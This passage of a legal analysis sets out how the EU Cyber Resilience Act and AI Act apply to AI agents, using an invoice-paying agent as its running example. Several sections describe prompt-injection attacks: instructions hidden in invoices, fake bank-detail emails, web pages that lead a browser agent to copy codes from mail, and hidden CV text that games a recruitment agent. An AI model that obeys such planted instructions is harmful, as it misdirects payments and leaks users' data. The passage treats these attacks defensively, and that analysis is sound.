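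A vendor's duties for a connector depend on who installs it. A vendor that ships a calendar connector inside its agent has integrated it and must vet it. If a customer later adds another connector from a public directory, the vendor did not choose that code, and the connector's author may be a volunteer outside the Act. Under Recital 20, merely hosting software on an open repository or package manager does not count as making it available on the market, so the directory's host is a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially itself. The vendor's risk assessment must still cover reasonably foreseeable use, and a vendor that built its agent to accept outside connectors can foresee that customers will install bad ones.

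An employee who tells the invoice agent to "pay this supplier on the day the bill arrives" is only using it. Someone who sells instructions is harder to classify. A file of plain English is probably not software on its own, so its author is probably not a manufacturer. This changes if the author bundles the file with scripts, or sells a ready-to-run agent that follows it under the author's own name. These offers might look similar to a customer, but the seller's duties would range from none to all of the manufacturer's.

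Nannini and colleagues note that earlier legal scholarship had found the AI Act's fixed roles hard to apply when agents adapt, delegate and work across chains of tools. The Cyber Resilience Act's roles are somewhat easier to apply because a product normally carries its manufacturer's name. The Act is weakest on permissions that a customer adds after the sale.

### When an employer grants new permissions

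Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that buys the invoice agent and connects it to a payment system almost never becomes the manufacturer, however drastic the change. Article 22 requires both a substantial modification and making the modified product available on the market, and a company that keeps the agent for its own staff does not make it available. An accounting firm that installs a modified version on its clients' computers does make it available, so the firm becomes the manufacturer if the modification is substantial.

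Whether the connection is configuration or modification still matters, because it indicates which risks the vendor had to consider beforehand and determines the legal position of anyone who makes the change commercially.

The clearest case of configuration is switching on a function that the vendor built, described and assessed but left off. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a production monitoring system sold with its automated controls disabled. Turning them on was not a substantial modification because the manufacturer's original risk assessment covered their later activation, along with safeguards such as an operator override. Similarly, if the vendor supplies a payment function and the employer only enters bank credentials and chooses a limit within the permitted range, the employer has configured the agent.

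At the other extreme, suppose the vendor had sold a version that only reads invoices and drafts entries, and the employer's IT department wrote its own link to the bank. In another of the draft's examples, a new version of a dashboard that displays data from machines can also adjust and restart them. The Commission treats this as a substantial modification because a tool for observing machines has become one for controlling them. The link to the bank changes the agent in much the same way, from drafting payments to making them.

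Many real cases fall in between, because general-purpose agents come with an open interface for tools. A new tool can turn a harmless agent into one that moves money, although one could argue that connecting it is configuration, since the vendor designed the agent to accept such connections. The Commission's draft suggests asking whether a change creates new routes or methods of attack, or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. It expressly rejects judging a change by its scale or complexity. By that standard, adding a payment connection is a serious change even if it takes one click.

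The best evidence is probably what the vendor told customers and what it assessed. Under the draft, instructions, sales materials and technical documentation establish what a product is for. If the vendor advertises an agent that "works with all your business systems", it can hardly argue that payments fall outside the intended purpose. If its instructions limit the agent to drafting and the program blocks payment tools, an employer that removes the block has gone beyond that purpose. A written warning alone is weaker evidence, because the vendor can foresee that some customers will ignore it. Likewise, an employer that uses a slider to raise the payment limit from 5,000 to 20,000 euros is using an option the vendor offered, but editing the program to remove the limit goes beyond what the vendor offered.

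The draft states that a company providing technical support for someone else's open-source software does not place it on the market unless it substantially modifies the software as part of the service. A consultant hired by the employer to add a bank link to a drafting-only agent could therefore become a manufacturer, at least of the modified part, and may not expect this from a short job. The employer's own IT staff could write the same code without anyone becoming a manufacturer, because the Act focuses on supply.

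Under the AI Act the result is almost the reverse. Paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use, so an employer that gives the agent permission to make payments normally remains a deployer. Recruitment is listed. If the employer tells the agent, which can already read the company's mail, to rank incoming job applications, then on the natural reading of Article 25 it has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has added no permission and supplies the agent to nobody. It would need to meet the full high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. An employer that records only technical changes could easily miss this change of purpose, because it may consist of a single sentence in the agent's instructions.

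### Checking a model that the vendor only rents

Because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole agent, it has to examine parts that it did not write. Article 13(5) requires it to exercise due diligence when it integrates third-party components, so that they do not compromise the product's security. This duty covers free components that nobody supplies commercially, and it still applies when the manufacturer has paid for a component's development. In one of the European Commission's examples, a manufacturer funds a new feature in a volunteer's open-source project. The funding does not make the volunteer a manufacturer, and the company must still vet the software when it integrates it.

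In recital 34, European Union legislators list four possible checks: whether the component has a CE marking, whether it receives regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and how it performs in additional security tests. A manufacturer does not always need all four, because the diligence required depends on the component's risk. These checks suit an ordinary code library well. A competent developer could do the first three in an afternoon for a library that reads PDF invoices, for example.

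The vendor has to assess a rented model with similar care, but the model is harder to check. It will generally have no CE marking, because the Act does not normally cover it. The model company may announce new versions without explaining how they resist attacks. Vulnerability databases record faults in identifiable software, so they are poorly suited to recording a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an invoice. The remaining option is testing, which a small vendor can do. It can send the agent a few hundred invoices with planted instructions, count how many lead to a wrong payment, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

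Article 53 of the AI Act helps the vendor somewhat by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, input and output formats, technical instructions for integration, and information about the training data. It does not have to state how often the model follows hidden instructions when it has access to a mailbox and a bank account, and the provider could not know that for every agent anyway.

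The contract can fill some gaps in the documentation. A vendor should ask for a fixed, dated version of the model, notice before the model company changes or withdraws it, and a contact for security reports. Large model companies rarely negotiate with small customers, so a small vendor may have to choose among standard terms. If a company offers no fixed version, the vendor cannot be sure that last month's test results still apply to the model it is using.

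A vendor that downloads a model with public weights, by contrast, can freeze the model and test it repeatedly, knowing that it has not changed. But the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The vendor may therefore get less information from the developer, and it has no supplier to contact when something goes wrong.

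As part of its due diligence under recital 34, a vendor that finds a vulnerability in a component should tell whoever makes or maintains the component, fix the vulnerability and, where applicable, share the fix. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, a manufacturer need not make this report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer. The vendor cannot repair a model it rents, but it can protect its customers by changing the surrounding program, for example by requiring approval for any payment to a new bank account.

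### When fine-tuning creates a model provider

Many vendors fine-tune the model they use. Under the AI Act, this could make the vendor a provider of a general-purpose model as well as of an agent. The Commission's non-binding July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set an indicative threshold, under which a vendor becomes a model provider if its fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

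An ordinary vendor's fine-tuning will not come close to one third of the compute used to train the original model. Suppose the invoice vendor fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 invoices of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the invoices takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If the developer trained the original model on ten trillion tokens, it used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The vendor has added 0.002 per cent to that, and would need about 1.7 billion such invoices to pass one third.

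Vendors often do not know how much compute the original model took, because developers may not publish it. If the vendor cannot estimate it either, the guidelines instead use one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The invoice vendor would use less than one per cent of the lower figure.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, including the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties for such models. Crossing the threshold is a realistic concern mainly for companies that train a small open model intensively.

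The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of risk, because a short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and a very long one may only improve its Finnish. Still, a behavioural test would leave thousands of small companies unsure whether they were model providers. The threshold also does not reduce the invoice vendor's obligations as the agent's manufacturer. If its fine-tuning makes the agent easier to deceive, the vendor remains responsible under the Cyber Resilience Act.

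A vendor can also become a model's provider without training anything. Under the same guidelines, a vendor counts as the provider if it builds a model into a system for the EU market even though the model's developer has clearly excluded its use in the EU. Vendors should therefore check an open model's licence for such an exclusion before choosing it.

### Open-source agents

Many agents and most agent frameworks have public code, but this alone does not make them free and open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's draft also requires a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software. An agent whose code only paying customers can see does not qualify, and one whose licence forbids commercial use presumably doesn't either.

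If the software qualifies, the responsible party under the draft is whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. Someone who contributes code without that control has no duties, even with the technical right to change the code. A contributor who wrote half of an agent may therefore have no duties for it.

That person or organisation is a manufacturer only if it supplies the software commercially, which mostly means making money from it. Charging for the agent or some of its features counts. So does giving security updates only to donors, because the donation then works as a price. Selling optional training or consultancy does not count if anyone can install the software without buying these services. Sponsorship does not count either, even if a company pays for a specific feature, as long as the result is free for everyone.

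Agent developers often make money by selling a related service, and the draft is fairly strict about this. In one example, a free open-source VPN app lets users pay for extra servers. The Commission treats the app as commercially supplied because the publisher monetises other services through it. An agent framework with a built-in option to buy hosted monitoring looks similar, even if the framework works without the monitoring. If the company sold the monitoring separately and the framework had no link to it, the case would be closer to optional consultancy. For a company that gives away a framework to attract customers, this difference determines whether it is a steward or a manufacturer.

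The law on donations is less settled. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. Yet Orrick reports that, under the Commission's final guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if the donations exceed costs. The Commission's reading is better for volunteers, whose donation income can jump unexpectedly, but a court would not have to follow it.

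If a company offers paid and free editions of nearly the same agent, the guidance treats them as different products. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who offers both is also the manufacturer of the paid edition but has no duties for the free one.

#### What a steward owes

A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use and helps ensure its viability. The draft counts a company as a steward if it builds a component for its own products and also publishes it for free, as many developers of agent frameworks do. A non-profit can also be a steward, even if it earns money from the software, if it devotes all its earnings after costs to its non-profit objectives. One example in the draft is a non-profit whose browser earns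 money through search engine partnerships.

Article 24 requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with market surveillance authorities. Their reporting duties depend on what they do. A foundation that only manages a project's brand and events need not report. If it runs the project's code servers, it must report severe incidents that affect them, and if it also supplies engineers, it must report any exploited vulnerabilities it becomes aware of. Authorities cannot impose administrative fines on stewards under the Act, as the European Commission's page on open source confirms. Stewards are also not allowed to apply the CE marking, so a business that installs a steward's agent gets no declaration that the agent meets the security requirements.

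#### The hobby maintainer

Suppose a student publishes a free AI agent that manages email and calendars, and half a million people install it. The student accepts donations but sells nothing. On the Commission's reading, the student has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, regardless of how many people use the agent or what permissions it has. The student cannot be a steward either, because stewards must be legal persons.

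The AI Act adds little, because it generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency duties. A business that runs the student's agent is a deployer. A company that builds the agent into a commercial product must vet it and is responsible for the finished product as its manufacturer. Private users who install the agent directly get it from the student, with no such company involved.

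The exemption has a good justification. European Union legislators wanted to encourage open development, and a volunteer faced with a conformity assessment might stop publishing, which would harm much commercial software. But the argument is strongest for components, which a manufacturer will examine before they reach customers. A finished agent reaches users directly and may be able to send mail from half a million accounts on its first day. It would be reasonable to expect something like a steward's security policy from whoever controls such a project, though probably not from every student with a repository.

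If the student offers a paid version with extra features, they become its manufacturer. Charging for support is less risky. Even if the student bundles support with access to the agent, the draft does not treat this as commercial as long as the price only recovers actual costs, including reasonable living expenses. If the student transfers the project to a foundation that maintains it for commercial use, the foundation will probably be a steward.

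Under Recital 21, the Commission can set up voluntary security attestation programmes for free software. People other than the developer, including users, public administrations and manufacturers that build on the software, can start or pay for an attestation. A company that relies on the student's agent could then pay for an examination that the student could not afford.

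## Finding the agent's risk class and who must assess it

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor of the invoice agent can assess its own product, and so can the makers of most other installed agents. The main exception is a web browser with a built-in agent, whose maker will probably need a notified body to assess it. The AI Act classifies agents separately, by their use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act but belongs to the lowest class under the Cyber Resilience Act.

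### The Cyber Resilience Act's four classes

A product's class mostly determines who checks it. The security requirements are the same in every class, although each manufacturer applies them in proportion to its product's risks.

| Class | Products | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Everything the Act does not list | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | 19 categories, including browsers, password managers, operating systems and home assistants | The manufacturer, if it fully applies suitable standards; otherwise a notified body |
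| Important, class II | Four categories, including firewalls and the software that runs virtual machines | A notified body, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Certain security hardware, such as smartcards | A certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

A manufacturer that needs a notified body can usually choose between two procedures. In one, the notified body examines the product's design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then makes sure that what it sells matches the approved type. In the other, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system for designing, producing and maintaining its products. The second probably suits an agent that changes every few weeks, because under the first the manufacturer must return to the notified body with any change that may affect conformity. A small company with one product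 and no formal quality system might still find the first cheaper.

Manufacturers of free and open-source software have an easier route. Under Article 32(5), they can assess an important product themselves if they publish the technical file. This applies even to class II products (Sorena AI, *FAQ item index*, 2026).

### Why holding passwords does not make an agent a password manager

The invoice agent stores a password for the company's mailbox and a key to its bank's payment service. Class I includes password managers, which the Commission describes broadly in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392. Springlex's *Important products with digital elements* (2025), a consultancy's copy of the text, describes them as products that store passwords on a device or a remote server, including for use by other applications. Read alone, that description could fit the invoice agent.

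A product belongs to a listed category only if it has that category's core functionality. Under Article 7, building an important product into another product does not by itself make the larger product important. The recitals to the implementing regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2025), give the example of a news app, which does not become a browser by embedding one. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance likewise treats each product as having one core functionality and its other functions as ancillary.

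One way to apply the test is to imagine the product without the function in question. The invoice agent could still read and pay bills if the vendor moved the passwords into a separate vault, but a password manager that stored no passwords would have no purpose. The agent's core functionality is therefore processing invoices, which puts the agent in the default class.

For the same reason, the invoice agent falls outside the category for identity and access management. Products in that category authenticate users or determine who may open which system, and they include software that controls privileged accounts within an organisation. The invoice agent uses access that somebody else has granted. It enforces its own 5,000-euro limit, but that limit restricts only the agent itself.

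Tools for controlling agents may be classified differently. Suppose a company sells a gateway that holds the keys for all of a customer's agents and decides which agent can open which system. The gateway is probably an important product of class I, because controlling access is its core functionality and the Commission's description covers access by systems as well as by people. A filter that screens incoming traffic for hidden instructions might count as a firewall, which is in class II. The description of firewalls includes application firewalls and anti-spam gateways, but it also requires protection from unauthorised access. Blocking a planted email may not meet that requirement, because the email arrives through a channel that the customer opened deliberately.

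The tools that restrain agents face stricter assessment than the agents themselves because a customer may route fifty agents through one gateway, and a flaw in that gateway would expose every system those agents can reach.

Some agents are important products because of their main job. An agent that collects security data from across a network, correlates it and presents possible attacks to staff has the core functionality of a security information and event management system, which is in class I. It is harder to tell which agents count as smart home assistants. That category covers products that take requests in natural language and then either give access to other services or operate connected devices "in residential settings". If "in residential settings" applies only to the devices, almost any personal agent that can open a calendar would qualify. The category's name begins with "smart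 home", so it more likely covers assistants intended for use in the home. Nannini and colleagues list the category as a possible trigger for personal assistants in general. The maker of a consumer desktop agent should therefore record why it thinks the category does or does not apply.

### Agent browsers

The Commission's description of browsers includes "browsers with AI agent integration". A browser with a built-in agent is therefore an important product of class I, even if the user must approve every click.

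Its maker can assess it alone only by fully applying harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing) or a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise, a third party must assess it, as cyberresilienceact.eu explains. ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, is writing the standard for browsers, EN 304 617. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the ETSI group had explicitly excluded agent browsers from it.

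The exclusion was still in the August draft of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), which ETSI submitted for public enquiry and vote. The draft quotes the Commission's full description of the category, including agent browsers, but a few paragraphs later it puts browsers with AI agent integration "out of the scope of the present document".

This structure may explain earlier evidence that the standard would cover agents. W3C's *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026) contains the minutes of a March meeting at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. One participant asked whether the standard's scope included "agentic things", and another answered by quoting a scope text that did. That text matches the Commission's description of the category almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that ETSI ever planned to cover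 agents. The enquiry could still lead ETSI to change the scope, but ETSI would then have to write requirements and tests for agents, which would take much longer than editing the scope text.

#### What the missing standard means for the maker

Once the Commission cites EN 304 617 in the Official Journal, the maker of an ordinary browser can follow the standard and assess the browser without a notified body. The maker of an agent browser could follow the same standard in full and still get no presumption of conformity, because the presumption applies only within the standard's scope. That maker will need a notified body unless common specifications or a suitable certification scheme cover the product.

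For now the two makers are in the same position. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission had cited no standard under the Cyber Resilience Act by that date, so no product had a presumption of conformity. The difference will matter if the Commission cites the browser standard before the security requirements start to apply in December 2027.

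A maker probably can't limit the outside assessment to the agent, because the current draft of EN 304 617 excludes the whole browser if it has an agent. Without that exclusion, the maker could argue that the standard deals with encryption, extensions and stored data, and that only the agent remains, since Article 32(2) sends a class I product to a notified body only for the requirements that no suitable standard covers. The maker can still run the standard's tests and give the results to the notified body as evidence. An annex to ETSI's draft also covers reusing the original developer's evidence for a browser derived from another company's browser. That could save a small company a lot of work if it has added an agent to an existing open-source browser.

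The open-source exception may also help, but only if the whole product qualifies. A maker that adds a proprietary agent to an open-source browser engine cannot rely on the engine's licence to qualify.

#### Whether the exclusion is reasonable

The best argument for the exclusion is that an agent can get around ordinary browser security without breaking it. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a protection called the same-origin policy, and ETSI's draft has requirements and tests for it. But an agent may read hidden instructions on a shopping site, open the user's mail in another tab and copy a security code back to the first site. The policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent acts with the user's own access. An agent browser could therefore pass the draft's tests for separating websites and still let an attacker steal the user's data, in which case a presumption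 of conformity would be misleading.

However, the exclusion leaves notified bodies without common tests. One may require hundreds of simulated attacks, while another may accept a written explanation of the design. A maker can choose among them, so it has some incentive to look for the least demanding one.

A company can also avoid the category by supplying the agent separately from the browser. If it sells a plain browser and an extension that adds an agent, the browser may fall within the standard, while the extension may belong to the default class because its core functionality is carrying out tasks in a browser the user already has. The final guidance partly supports this, since it treats separately sold modules as products of their own. An authority would have a good case against a company that advertised the two together and installed both by default. But if the user chooses the extension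 separately, the company could probably assess both products itself, even though the user would face the same risk as with a built-in agent.

The invoice agent may also contain a small browser for downloading bills from suppliers' websites. The agent remains in the default class for the same reason as the news app.

The classes follow familiar types of product, which makes them fairly easy to apply, but they don't directly account for permissions. The invoice agent can pay out 5,000 euros without asking anyone, yet its vendor assesses it alone, while a browser agent that asks for confirmation before every purchase needs an outside assessor. The Commission can add categories to the important list through delegated acts, so it could create one for agents that make payments or administer other systems. It would have to define the category by core functionality, but "acts without approval" describes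 how a product works more than what it is for.

### When an agent is a high-risk AI system

The AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that requires third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. An agent that adjusts the speed of a lift could qualify. The Cyber Resilience Act is not one of those laws, so an agent browser does not become high-risk merely because it needs assessment by a notified body under that Act.

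Most high-risk agents will be classified as such under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. These include recruitment, managing workers, scoring people's creditworthiness, marking exams and operating critical infrastructure. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent's design is irrelevant to this classification. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes may run on the same model and call tools in the same way, yet only the first is high-risk.

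The invoice agent is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list paying a company's suppliers. Suppose the vendor sells the same software for recruitment, where it reads applications, extracts each candidate's experience, writes a score into a database and sends rejections. The agent can no longer move money, which was its most dangerous permission, but it is now high-risk because Annex III covers analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It would need the full set of controls, including risk management, data quality checks, logs and effective human oversight.

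Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task. An agent that only copies applicants' phone numbers into a form might qualify. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their abilities is profiling, so an agent that does this cannot qualify. Scheduling interviews is clerical if the agent offers everyone the next free slot, but Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent that routes candidates by their attributes is high-risk.

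The difference between the two versions makes sense if the aim is to protect people who have no say in how the agent is used. The company that installs the invoice agent chooses its payment limit and bears most of the loss if the agent fails. A rejected applicant did not choose the agent and may never learn that it misread a CV. The AI Act does much less to protect a company from the risk that its own agent will empty its account.

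Adding features that could look like minor improvements to an accounting program can also bring the invoice agent under a listed use. If the vendor adds a feature that decides which private customers may pay in instalments, the agent is assessing creditworthiness. If the agent handles staff expenses and starts rating employees on how carefully they spend, it may be monitoring workers' behaviour.

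High-risk AI systems usually don't need an outside assessment under the AI Act. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider checks its own quality system and technical file through an internal procedure. The maker of the recruitment agent can therefore declare that its product complies with the AI Act without involving a notified body, while a browser that books restaurant tables may need a notified body's assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

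### Agents whose uses the maker cannot predict

Many agents have no single use. Suppose the invoice vendor expands its product into an "office agent" that can do anything a human assistant could do with a mailbox and a spreadsheet. One customer uses it to pay bills and another to shortlist job candidates. The vendor may not learn about the second use until something goes wrong.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. The draft treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently restrict it or rule those uses out. This applies especially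 where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as they would be for the office agent.

A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding a use in its terms of service. If the terms prohibit using the agent for recruitment but the vendor's website shows it sorting CVs, the agent would still be high-risk under the draft. Under the draft, the vendor should describe any limits clearly and consistently in all its materials.

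A strong objection is that a vendor's silence about a use does not show that the vendor intended it. Article 3(12) refers to the use "intended by the provider", including its specific context and conditions, and a vendor that has never thought about recruitment has not intended it. Article 25 also implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk, because it covers what happens when a customer turns one into a high-risk system. If every unrestricted system were high-risk from the start, that rule would apply mainly to customers that ignored a restriction.

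Still, the Commission's position is better than letting providers avoid the high-risk rules by staying silent. If silence were enough, a provider could advertise an agent for "any office task", profit from its use in recruitment and leave customers to work out that they had become providers themselves. But the guidelines are not binding, and the final version may be less strict. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should give more detail on customers that change a system's purpose.

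Nannini and colleagues see two main choices for the maker of such an agent. The maker can restrict the agent's purpose through contracts and technical limits, or design the agent for the most demanding use it can foresee.

Restricting the agent's use is cheaper, but hard to enforce. The office agent's vendor could leave out connections to recruitment software and instruct the agent to refuse requests to rank people. But applications also arrive by email, so a customer could still get applicants ranked by asking for "a table of these twelve documents, best first". The draft guidelines do not require a perfect barrier. A vendor would be in a strong position if it stated the limit everywhere, built reasonable blocks and acted when it found a customer ignoring the limit. A clear exclusion can also free the vendor from having to help a customer that makes the agent high-risk.

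Designing for the most demanding use would let customers use the agent for recruitment, but the vendor would have to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, including those that only want to sort their mail. It would also be hard to do properly. To test for bias in hiring, the vendor needs to know roughly which jobs and applicants the agent will deal with, and it would learn little about credit scoring from those tests.

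A more practical option is to sell two editions. The general edition would exclude all listed uses, and a recruitment edition would have its own documentation, tests and oversight features. The vendor would have to keep customers from using the cheaper general edition for recruitment, but it could at least offer them a lawful alternative.

An agent that can browse, store passwords and monitor a network, when none of these is its main function, probably lacks the core functionality of any important category under the Cyber Resilience Act. It would then belong to the default class. A vendor that advertises its agent as able to do everything may therefore make its assessment easier under this Act, but harder under the AI Act.

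The Commission has published little else on how to classify agents. Its short answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents fall under the ordinary rules, but calls the Commission's views "only preliminary". It also mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, so more detailed advice may follow.

### When both laws require an assessment

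Some high-risk AI systems, such as the installed recruitment agent, are also products under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of that Act, such a system satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, including those on handling vulnerabilities, and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

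That last condition makes the shortcut harder to use. Article 15 lists attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning a model's training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements are written for all software and do not mention these attacks. A maker that treated those requirements as a generic checklist and ignored the attacks could not honestly declare the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

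The shortcut also covers only cybersecurity, so the recruitment agent must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, data, logging and human oversight. The shortcut is relevant to whether the maker protected the agent well enough against candidates who hide text in a CV to make the agent award full marks, but not to whether the agent underrates people with career breaks. Complying with the AI Act does not, in turn, prove compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act.

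The AI Act's assessment procedure normally takes precedence over the Cyber Resilience Act's. The maker of the recruitment agent follows the AI Act's internal procedure, which covers the security requirements of both laws. If the AI Act requires a notified body, as it may for biometric systems, that body can also check the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, provided the authorities have confirmed that it is competent in cybersecurity.

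For important and critical products, Article 12(3) keeps the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for cybersecurity if that Act requires an outside assessment and the AI Act does not. The maker assesses everything else alone. Without this exception, the maker of an agent browser could avoid the notified body by selling the browser for recruitment, because the AI Act's internal procedure would replace the stricter one.

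| Agent | Cyber Resilience Act class | High-risk under the AI Act? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Default | No | The vendor |
| Installed agent that ranks applicants | Default | Yes | The vendor, in one procedure under the AI Act |
| Agent browser for general use | Important, class I | Depends on how the maker presents and restricts it | A notified body for cybersecurity, while no suitable standard exists |
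| Agent browser sold for ranking applicants | Important, class I | Yes | A notified body for cybersecurity and the maker for the rest |
| Website-only agent that ranks applicants | Not covered | Yes | The provider, under the AI Act alone |

The website-only agent is not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so its provider cannot use Article 12 and must show directly that the agent meets Article 15. The agent's use makes this one of the few cases in which a website-only agent faces binding security requirements of its own.

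The matching paragraph in the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It will have little practical effect until December 2027, when the duties it connects begin to apply.

### The state of the standards

Two sets of European standards matter for agents, but no cited standard in either set covers agents specifically. The Commission requested one set under the Cyber Resilience Act (request M/606) and the other under the AI Act (request M/613).

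According to Nannini and colleagues, ETSI is writing seventeen standards under M/606 for particular types of product, including operating systems, firewalls and browsers. CEN and CENELEC are working on general standards for all products. ETSI's list follows the important categories, so it includes no standard specifically for agents. A general standard could in principle help the maker of an agent browser, because Article 32(2) does not require a standard to be specific to one category. But it would have to cover all the relevant security requirements in enough detail to test them, and a standard written for every product may not do that for an agent.

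The most relevant standard under M/613 is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Nannini and colleagues say its scope includes access control and privilege management for systems that call tools. They report that it gives the example of an email agent that only needs to read mail and so should not be able to send or delete it. The standard also lists open-ended code execution as a risk. These topics are closer to the real problems of agents than anything in the browser standard.

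But prEN 18282 was still a confidential working draft when they examined the standards in January 2026. They also note that it was drafted too early to take account of recent security research on agents. The Future Society, a think tank they cite, expected the AI standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". CEN and CENELEC had decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, only the quality management standard was out by 21 October. It covers how a provider should organise its compliance work, but not how to stop an agent from following instructions planted in an email.

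ETSI has also published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British code of practice, which says that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its functions require. This is useful advice for the vendor of the invoice agent. But EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under either request, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Nannini and colleagues warn that companies often misunderstand this. A buyer should not take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that an agent meets EU law.

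The missing harmonised standards are inconvenient for the invoice vendor, but it can still assess its own agent because self-assessment in the default class never requires one. The vendor has to explain in its technical file how it identified the agent's risks and why its protections are adequate. It can use EN 304 223 as a checklist and take attack scenarios from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by OWASP, a non-profit that documents software security risks. If a harmonised standard later requires more, the vendor can use its record of what it tested to see what to add.

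The maker of an agent browser has less time to wait. It should approach a notified body well before December 2027, agree with it on how to test the agent, and use ETSI's draft for the ordinary browser functions. The Act requires member states to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, but a body competent to test firewalls may never have tested an agent. If the maker starts late, removing the agent may be the quickest lawful way to keep selling the browser.

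## Applying the security requirements to an agent's permissions

Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor may sell an agent that makes payments without approval, but probably not one that lets the text of an email determine where the money goes. Annex I, Part I of the Act lists thirteen security properties that a product must have where they apply. The manufacturer uses its risk assessment to decide how to apply each one, and must justify in the technical file any that it leaves out.

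Eight of the thirteen security requirements directly concern an agent's permissions. Most of these translate fairly easily into features of the invoice agent. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is much harder to translate, because no known method reliably stops language models from following an attacker's instructions.

### What the requirements mean for the invoice agent

A product must have a secure default configuration, and the customer must be able to reset it to its original state. Automatic payment should therefore be off when a company installs the invoice agent, or work only for suppliers whose bank details an employee has confirmed. The company can then choose to widen the permission. A reset should also clear any memory the agent keeps between tasks, because otherwise a planted note that a supplier "has a new account" could survive the reset. The vendor and a business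 customer can agree on a less secure default only for a tailor-made product, and letting each customer choose a payment limit does not make the agent tailor-made.

The access control requirement calls for protection from unauthorised access, through measures such as authentication, and for reports of possible unauthorised access. A login screen alone does not protect an agent that acts on email. A stranger who cannot log in to the company's bank account can still email the company, and if the agent does what the email says, the stranger has used the company's bank access. Security engineers call a program that outsiders misuse in this way a "confused deputy". The invoice agent needs to distinguish the people who may instruct it from the people whose mail it only processes.

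The integrity requirement comes closest to describing planted instructions. The manufacturer must protect data, "commands, programs and configuration" against manipulation that the user has not authorised. A payment order is a command, and if the agent copies the account number from the latest email, a criminal can change that order by sending a fake notice of new bank details. The vendor can prevent this by having the program take account numbers from a supplier register that only a logged-in employee can edit. The agent's standing instructions and its 5,000-euro limit are configuration, so an email must not be able to change those either.

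Data minimisation under the Act covers all data, not only personal data. The invoice agent needs bills and purchase orders, so it should have access to a separate invoice mailbox rather than the finance director's entire correspondence. The vendor should also send only the necessary parts of each message to the hosted model.

The manufacturer must limit the product's attack surface, "including external interfaces". For an agent, every tool it can call and every kind of content it can open is such an interface. If the invoice agent only needs to read PDF bills, the vendor should leave out web browsing and the ability to run code. This requirement is awkward for general-purpose agents, which vendors often promote by the number of systems they connect to. It does not forbid many connections, but it is a good reason to keep each one off until a customer needs it.

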